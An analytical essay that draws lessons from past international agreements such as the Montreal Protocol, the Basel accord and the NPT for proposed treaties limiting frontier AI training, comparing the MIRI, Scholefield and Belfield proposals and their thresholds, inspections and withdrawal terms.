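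DuPont came out in favour of international limits on CFCs in 1986. It faced possible American rules that wouldn't bind its European competitors, and it was better placed than most of them to make substitutes. These cost more, so few customers would buy them until a rule restricted CFCs. Yet in early March 1988 DuPont still told senators that the evidence didn't call for dramatic cuts. Later that month a NASA-led panel reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere, and the company promised to stop making CFCs. By then the evidence and DuPont's commercial interest favoured the same decision, so the case doesn't show which mattered more.

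The 1987 Montreal Protocol required richer members to halve their use of CFCs by 1999. It could take effect only after at least 11 states, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. Members then had to stop buying CFCs from non-members, and later to stop selling to them. South Korea, which was expanding its own production, joined in 1992 after realising that it could lose export markets. India and China would not join without financial help. In 1990 members created a fund to help poorer states switch to substitutes, worth up to $240 million over three years if both countries joined. Both did so within two years.

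Compliance with the Montreal Protocol has been very good. Every UN member belongs, and they have phased out about 99% of the substances on the treaty's list. When emissions of one CFC rose unexpectedly in the 2010s, scientists used air samples to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. Monitoring stations could detect cheating without anyone entering a factory, but air monitoring can't detect a secret training run.

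An AI equivalent of DuPont would be a company that earns more with the rule than without it. A developer that was unusually good at containing its agents could benefit if every competitor had to match it, and a chip maker could sell processors with built-in inspection features. But DuPont could sell other refrigerants in place of CFCs, while a developer that cancels a training run has no substitute to sell. The comparison therefore fits rules on containment much better than limits on capability.

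### Bank capital and the two largest markets

A bank's capital is the part of its funding, mostly shareholders' money, that absorbs losses before depositors suffer any. A bank with less capital is more likely to fail but can lend more cheaply, so competition between banks in different countries can drive them to hold less. After a debt crisis in Latin America in 1982, Congress told American regulators to set stricter minimums. American banks complained that Japanese rivals with much less capital were taking their business.

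In January 1987 the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England announced that they had agreed on a common standard for bank capital. Japan and West Germany disliked it, but their banks needed to operate in New York and London, where the two regulators could have imposed it on them. Japan accepted after winning a concession that let its banks count 45% of unrealised gains on shares as capital. In July 1988 twelve countries endorsed the accord in Basel, Switzerland. It required banks to hold $8 of capital for every $100 of ordinary business loans by the end of 1992. More than 100 countries later adopted it, although most had not helped write it and no treaty obliged them to follow it.

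This was a distributional conflict, and the parties with the most valuable markets largely decided the outcome, which broadly fits Krasner's argument. Banks complied with the accord's formal requirements, and the average capital ratio of large banks in the founding countries rose from 9.3% in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996. But the rules sorted loans into broad categories, and banks learned to take risks that the categories undercounted. Some banks that met the standard still failed in the 2008 crisis. A common AI test would similarly encourage developers to take risks that the test undercounted.

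Basel shows that a standard can spread without a treaty or foreign inspectors, as long as national regulators apply it and being shut out of major markets is expensive. However, the American and British regulators trusted each other and wanted roughly the same rule, which is not true of the American and Chinese governments. The United States could instead agree with Europe and then press others to follow, but a Chinese developer can train a model without access to either market, and people in both can download its weights.

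### Nuclear weapons and unequal duties

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) of 1968 gives its members different duties. The five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 may keep their weapons but promise to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members renounce nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in return for a share in civilian nuclear technology.

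India called this division discriminatory and never joined. West German and Japanese companies feared that inspectors would steal their industrial secrets while American plants went uninspected. President Johnson responded in 1967 by offering to open American civilian plants to the same inspections. The IAEA also agreed to concentrate on measuring nuclear material at fixed points, which gave inspectors less chance to study the rest of a plant. Finally, the treaty was limited to 25 years, after which members would decide whether to extend it. West Germany ratified in 1975 and Japan in 1976.

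Most states that promised not to acquire nuclear weapons under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have kept their promise, although many may never have wanted such weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons outside the treaty. North Korea left in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret programme, partly at a complex the IAEA had been visiting for years. In 1997 the agency adopted a stronger protocol that lets inspectors search for undeclared material in states that accept the protocol.

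International nuclear inspections expanded slowly. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that the IAEA's first rules covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and that its model agreement for full inspections came more than a decade after its founding in 1957. An AI agency could also start with a few sites, but AI developers have taken far less than a decade to go from chatbots to agents that break into other companies' networks.

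### Biological weapons and the missing inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans its members from having biological weapons but provides no inspectors. The Soviet Union had opposed inspections, while American officials doubted that inspections would work and thought the weapons had little military value. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where a permanent member can veto any action against itself. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. President Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

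From 1995 to 2001, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and site visits. According to Belfield, the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against it because companies feared losing trade secrets. In July 2001 the American government rejected the draft, saying that it wouldn't catch cheats and would expose both commercial and biodefence secrets. Industry pressure is only part of the explanation, because the government had its own secrets to protect and the new Bush administration was sceptical of arms-control treaties in general. The negotiations collapsed, and the convention never gained inspectors.

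Chemical companies, by contrast, supported the Chemical Weapons Convention, which governments signed in 1993. They helped test its inspections and limit what inspectors could see, and a company could cover sensitive equipment. The treaty also restricts trade in certain chemicals with non-members. American producers told the Senate that staying out could cost them about $600 million a year in exports, and the Senate approved the treaty in 1997. Fear of inspectors didn't have to decide the matter, because companies had these protections and stood to lose sales if the treaty failed.

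The technologies also differ. A militarily useful stock of nerve gas takes a large plant to make, while someone can grow a pathogen from a single vial. Training a frontier AI model resembles making chemical weapons because it needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. Once trained, the model is easy to copy, which makes it more like a pathogen. Inspectors are therefore much more likely to find an illegal training run than an illegal copy.

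### Three proposals for AI

The strictest proposal that draws on these treaties is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It contains a complete draft treaty, with a precedent for most articles. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. The treaty would also ban research that makes training more efficient, since developers could otherwise reach dangerous capabilities while staying below the limit.

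Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty that lets development continue unless testing shows too much danger. National AI safety institutes would choose a compute threshold and test models above it periodically during development. If they judged a risk unacceptable, the member state concerned would have to ensure that development paused. Accredited private auditors would examine the developer's security and management. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and an international research laboratory would get no exemption.

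Belfield proposes an agency modelled on the IAEA and a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the NPT's export rule, which requires inspections wherever exported nuclear material goes. The agency would set standards for national regulators and check that they followed them. States without its approval couldn't import large quantities of the most advanced chips.

| | Scher and colleagues | Scholefield and colleagues | Belfield |
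|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Monitoring above 10^22 FLOP, ban above 10^24 | A threshold that safety institutes set and revise | About 10^26 FLOP under national rules; for states, lack of the agency's approval |
| Members | The United States and China first, then as many states as possible | Must include the United States and China | American allies that make or buy advanced chips, probably without China |
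| Checks | Chip tracking, inspections, interviews with researchers, spying | Tests during development, audits, chip records, inspections | Chip registry, remote monitoring, later audits of data centres |
| Weakest point | Either leading power could block action against itself | Depends on tests that can't yet show a model is safe | Leaves out the main rival |

The Chinese model Kimi K2.5 shows how much the choice of compute threshold matters. Epoch AI estimates that its training used nearly six times as much computation as the MIRI draft would allow, so the draft would have prohibited it. Under a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the model would have faced no scrutiny, because it used about a seventeenth of that amount. Belfield says governments intended to raise the 10^26 figure over time, which would have exempted even more capable models.

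The MIRI draft borrows its inspections of suspicious sites from the Chemical Weapons Convention but changes who can block them. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its executive council vote against it within 12 hours. Under the MIRI draft, an inspection needs the consensus of an executive council whose first members are the United States and China. As written, this seems to let either government veto an inspection of its own data centre. The inspected state would also have to approve the inspectors. The convention is also a weaker precedent than it appears, because by 2025 no member had ever requested such an inspection.

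Enforcement against a leading power is just as doubtful. As a last resort, the draft allows members to sabotage, seize or bomb facilities being used to build superintelligence, which the text defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out humanity's destruction. Scher and colleagues cite military action against Iraq and Iran as precedents, but neither country had nuclear weapons. A threat to bomb American or Chinese data centres would be much less believable and much more dangerous. The clause might deter a small state from running a secret project, but it would do little to settle the central problem of whether the two largest AI powers can trust each other.

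The conditional treaty requires an institute to be convinced that a model's risk is acceptable, but evaluators still disagree about basic questions of scoring. If the American institute cleared a model that its Chinese counterpart considered dangerous, the treaty would need a way to decide between them. China has no official safety institute, although Scholefield and colleagues cite research identifying five Chinese organisations that do similar work. States would also enforce the pause on their own companies, so a government that wanted its company to win could delay enforcement.

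Belfield's proposal does not need China's consent because the companies that make advanced chips are mostly in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Many steps in the supply chain have only one to three suppliers, compared with 6 to 59 for each export-controlled nuclear good. He accepts that the plan would encourage smuggling, homegrown chips and ways to train with less computation. China has worked on all of these since he wrote in 2024. Belfield also expected shared safeguards to grow out of the AI summits, but the Paris summit dropped the risk thresholds that governments had promised in Seoul.

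### Who has to join first

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect once the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and 40 other states had ratified it. Because both superpowers had to ratify, neither would be bound while the other stayed free. The Montreal Protocol required ratification by countries that together accounted for a set share of world consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals, which gave similar protection without letting any single country hold up the treaty.

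Suppose the United States and its allies had 80% of the world's AI chips and China had 15%. If a treaty took effect once states with two-thirds of the chips had joined, it could start without China, and American developers might have to slow down while Chinese developers did not. Requiring both countries to join would prevent this, but either could then block the treaty by staying out. That risk is probably worth taking for a limit that would slow training. A duty to report incidents is a small enough burden that it could begin with whichever states are willing.

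Once a group of countries has founded an agreement, penalties for outsiders can help it grow, as Barrett's theory suggests and South Korea's decision to join the Montreal Protocol illustrates. Scholefield and colleagues cite a 2022 review by Hoffman and others, which found that treaties have worked better when they concern trade or finance and contain enforcement mechanisms. This finding supports using trade penalties in an AI agreement, but it doesn't prove that they would have the same effect in a security treaty. Trade agreements also offer members immediate profits, which may explain some of their success.

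Rewards for joining an agreement are harder to design for AI than for ozone, because a shipment of AI chips helps a country cheat in a way that money to convert a refrigerator factory doesn't. Nuclear assistance had this problem too. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. All three AI proposals consider sharing the benefits of AI with members. Giving members access to finished models through monitored data centres would be safer than giving them chips, though a country that wants independence from American suppliers will value it less.

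The MIRI researchers don't expect governments to accept their whole treaty at once, so they outline steps that start with joint declarations and continue with secure communication channels, confidential reports on important systems and advance notice of large training runs. The incident channel that the United States and China promised in September 2026 resembles one of the early steps. The later steps may not follow, because the two governments can benefit from a channel without ever wanting a limit.

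### Keeping the rules current

Adding a substance to the Montreal Protocol requires fresh ratifications, but members can tighten the limit on a listed substance by a two-thirds vote, which binds even those that voted against it. They soon used this power. In 1990 they replaced the original target of halving CFC use with a complete phase-out, and in 1992 richer members brought the deadline forward to 1996. Panels of scientists and engineers report at least every four years on the state of the ozone layer and the available substitutes. The panels give governments a common account of the problem but don't make the decisions.

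An AI agreement would need much more frequent revision than the Montreal Protocol, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation. If members reconsidered a computation limit only as often as the Protocol's assessment panels report, it would be badly out of date by the second meeting.

The MIRI draft addresses this by letting a technical body change definitions and thresholds between the conferences held every three years, unless the executive council vetoes the change. Only the council can amend the treaty itself; other members may suggest amendments but not vote on them. This would make revision faster and reflect where the chips and companies are, but it repeats the inequality that kept India out of the NPT. India, France or Brazil would be accepting limits that the United States and China could change without their consent.

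Neither superpower is likely to let a majority of other states tighten a limit on its companies. Members of the Montreal Protocol accepted such a rule partly because they had agreed on the list of substances in advance and industry expected substitutes. A treaty on AI training could achieve some of the same effect by setting a schedule at the start, such as halving the monitoring threshold each year unless both governments agreed to stop. Developers could then plan for the change, and inaction would no longer weaken the rule.

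### How members leave

Governments may be more willing to join an agreement if they know how they can leave it. Finke examined the exit terms of arms-control and environmental treaties, including the NPT, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Montreal Protocol and the Paris climate agreement. These terms mainly set out how an individual member can leave. None of the treaties specifies the conditions under which the whole treaty would end because it had achieved its purpose. A pause on AI development would need both kinds of terms, since most people who propose a pause expect development to resume when it becomes safe.

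Barbara Koremenos, a political scientist, explained the NPT's 25-year term in *Loosening the Ties That Bind* (2001). When governments don't know who will benefit most from an agreement, a limited term lets them learn from experience and renegotiate. This works less well if outside events make it hard to tell what the agreement has done. Neither Washington nor Beijing can be sure whom a limit on AI training would favour, which is a reason for a short term. But after a few years they might not know whether the treaty, better algorithms or a shortage of chips had changed the gap between their AI capabilities.

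Finke recommends that an agreement limiting training computation last five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing the limit, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If members couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. The idea comes from the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which governments committed to research on ozone and left the limits to what became the Montreal Protocol. Finke reverses the order by applying the limits first and setting the conditions for lifting them later.

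The order is sensible for a fast-moving technology, but the deadline gives bargaining power to whichever government wants the limits to end, because it can reject every proposed condition and then refuse an extension. Finke also warns that developers who expected an agreement to lapse could spend its last years building data centres and storing up research ideas, then start much larger training runs the day after it ended. Requiring the limits to loosen in steps would reduce that danger.

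Finke suggests four months' notice for a single member that wants to leave because of extraordinary events. Finke reasons that if an outsider acquired enough chips to catch up and began to build a data centre, a member could leave before the outsider was ready to train, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. This notice period is fairly short by past standards, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau analysed.

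The same four months' notice may be too short for the members that stay. If the departing country already had its chips and needed three months to train a new model, the others would have about seven months from the first notice to prepare. The MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice, and the departing state must hand over its large groups of chips or make them permanently unusable. That state would also remain subject to military action if it tried to build superintelligence.

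Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this goes beyond the withdrawal terms they could find in earlier treaties. They have good reason to go further, because a state could otherwise use membership to build up the means to race and then leave. North Korea, for example, kept its reactor when it left the NPT. But a great power that felt threatened enough to leave would be very unlikely to surrender its chips as it left, and one that foresaw such a threat might not join. Finke also argues that a treaty that leaves members too little freedom makes violations more likely. The two proposals therefore address different fears, and a compromise might let a departing state keep its chips while inspectors stayed until the notice period ended.

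Past exits suggest that no notice period can keep a determined state in a treaty for long. A fixed term can do so for years, but it doesn't preserve a bargain that an important member no longer wants. North Korea gave notice under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, suspended it with one day left, and in 2003 claimed that it needed to wait only one more day. The United States gave notice in 2001 that it was leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty because it thought the treaty's limits on missile defences prevented it from protecting itself. Japan waited until 1934 to give notice under the Washington Naval Treaty, which it couldn't leave before the end of 1936. By then, according to Finke, several members had already broken or evaded the limits on warships.

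### A biased sample

Studies of treaties mostly look at treaties that exist, which makes agreement seem easier than it is. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put its atomic weapons under international control. It wanted inspections in place before it gave up its bombs, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs gone first, and the talks failed. A survey of exit clauses would leave this case out because it produced no treaty. Yet it may be closer to the present situation than the Montreal Protocol is, because one side is again ahead in a new technology and neither side trusts the other enough to act first.

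Evidence from good compliance has a similar bias. Countries are more likely to accept a duty they find easy to meet, so their compliance doesn't show that the treaty changed their behaviour. The MIRI researchers write that precedents show a mechanism is politically possible, but not that it would work for AI. Earlier agreements also took a long time to reach. Thirteen years passed between the first warning about CFCs and the Montreal Protocol, and 23 between the first atomic bomb and the NPT. If AI negotiations took 13 years from the Bletchley summit, they would end in 2036.

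These differences affect some features of a treaty more than others.

| Obstacle | Feature that addresses it | Precedent | Where the comparison fails for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each side expects the other to cheat | Inspections, including at undeclared sites | The IAEA after 1997 | Inspectors can look for chips, but a finished model is easy to copy and hide |
| A capable state stays out | Named founders or a minimum share; trade limits on outsiders | NPT; Montreal Protocol | An outsider with its own chips could overtake the members |
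| Governments prefer different standards | The leading markets settle terms first | Basel accord | The two leading AI powers are rivals, and neither needs the other's market to train |
| Companies expect to lose money | A rule that creates demand for safer products | DuPont and CFC substitutes | Developers have no substitute for a more capable model |
| Inspectors could learn secrets | Limited access, with the leading state inspected too | NPT; Chemical Weapons Convention | People who have seen a training method can remember it |
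| Poorer states consider the rules unfair | Money or shared technology | Montreal's fund | Chips given as a reward can also train forbidden models |
| The limits go out of date | Binding adjustments and a scientific panel | Montreal Protocol | AI methods change in months, and leading states may refuse to let others outvote them |
| Members fear getting trapped | A limited term and notice before leaving | NPT's first 25 years | A few months' head start could matter much more than in past treaties |
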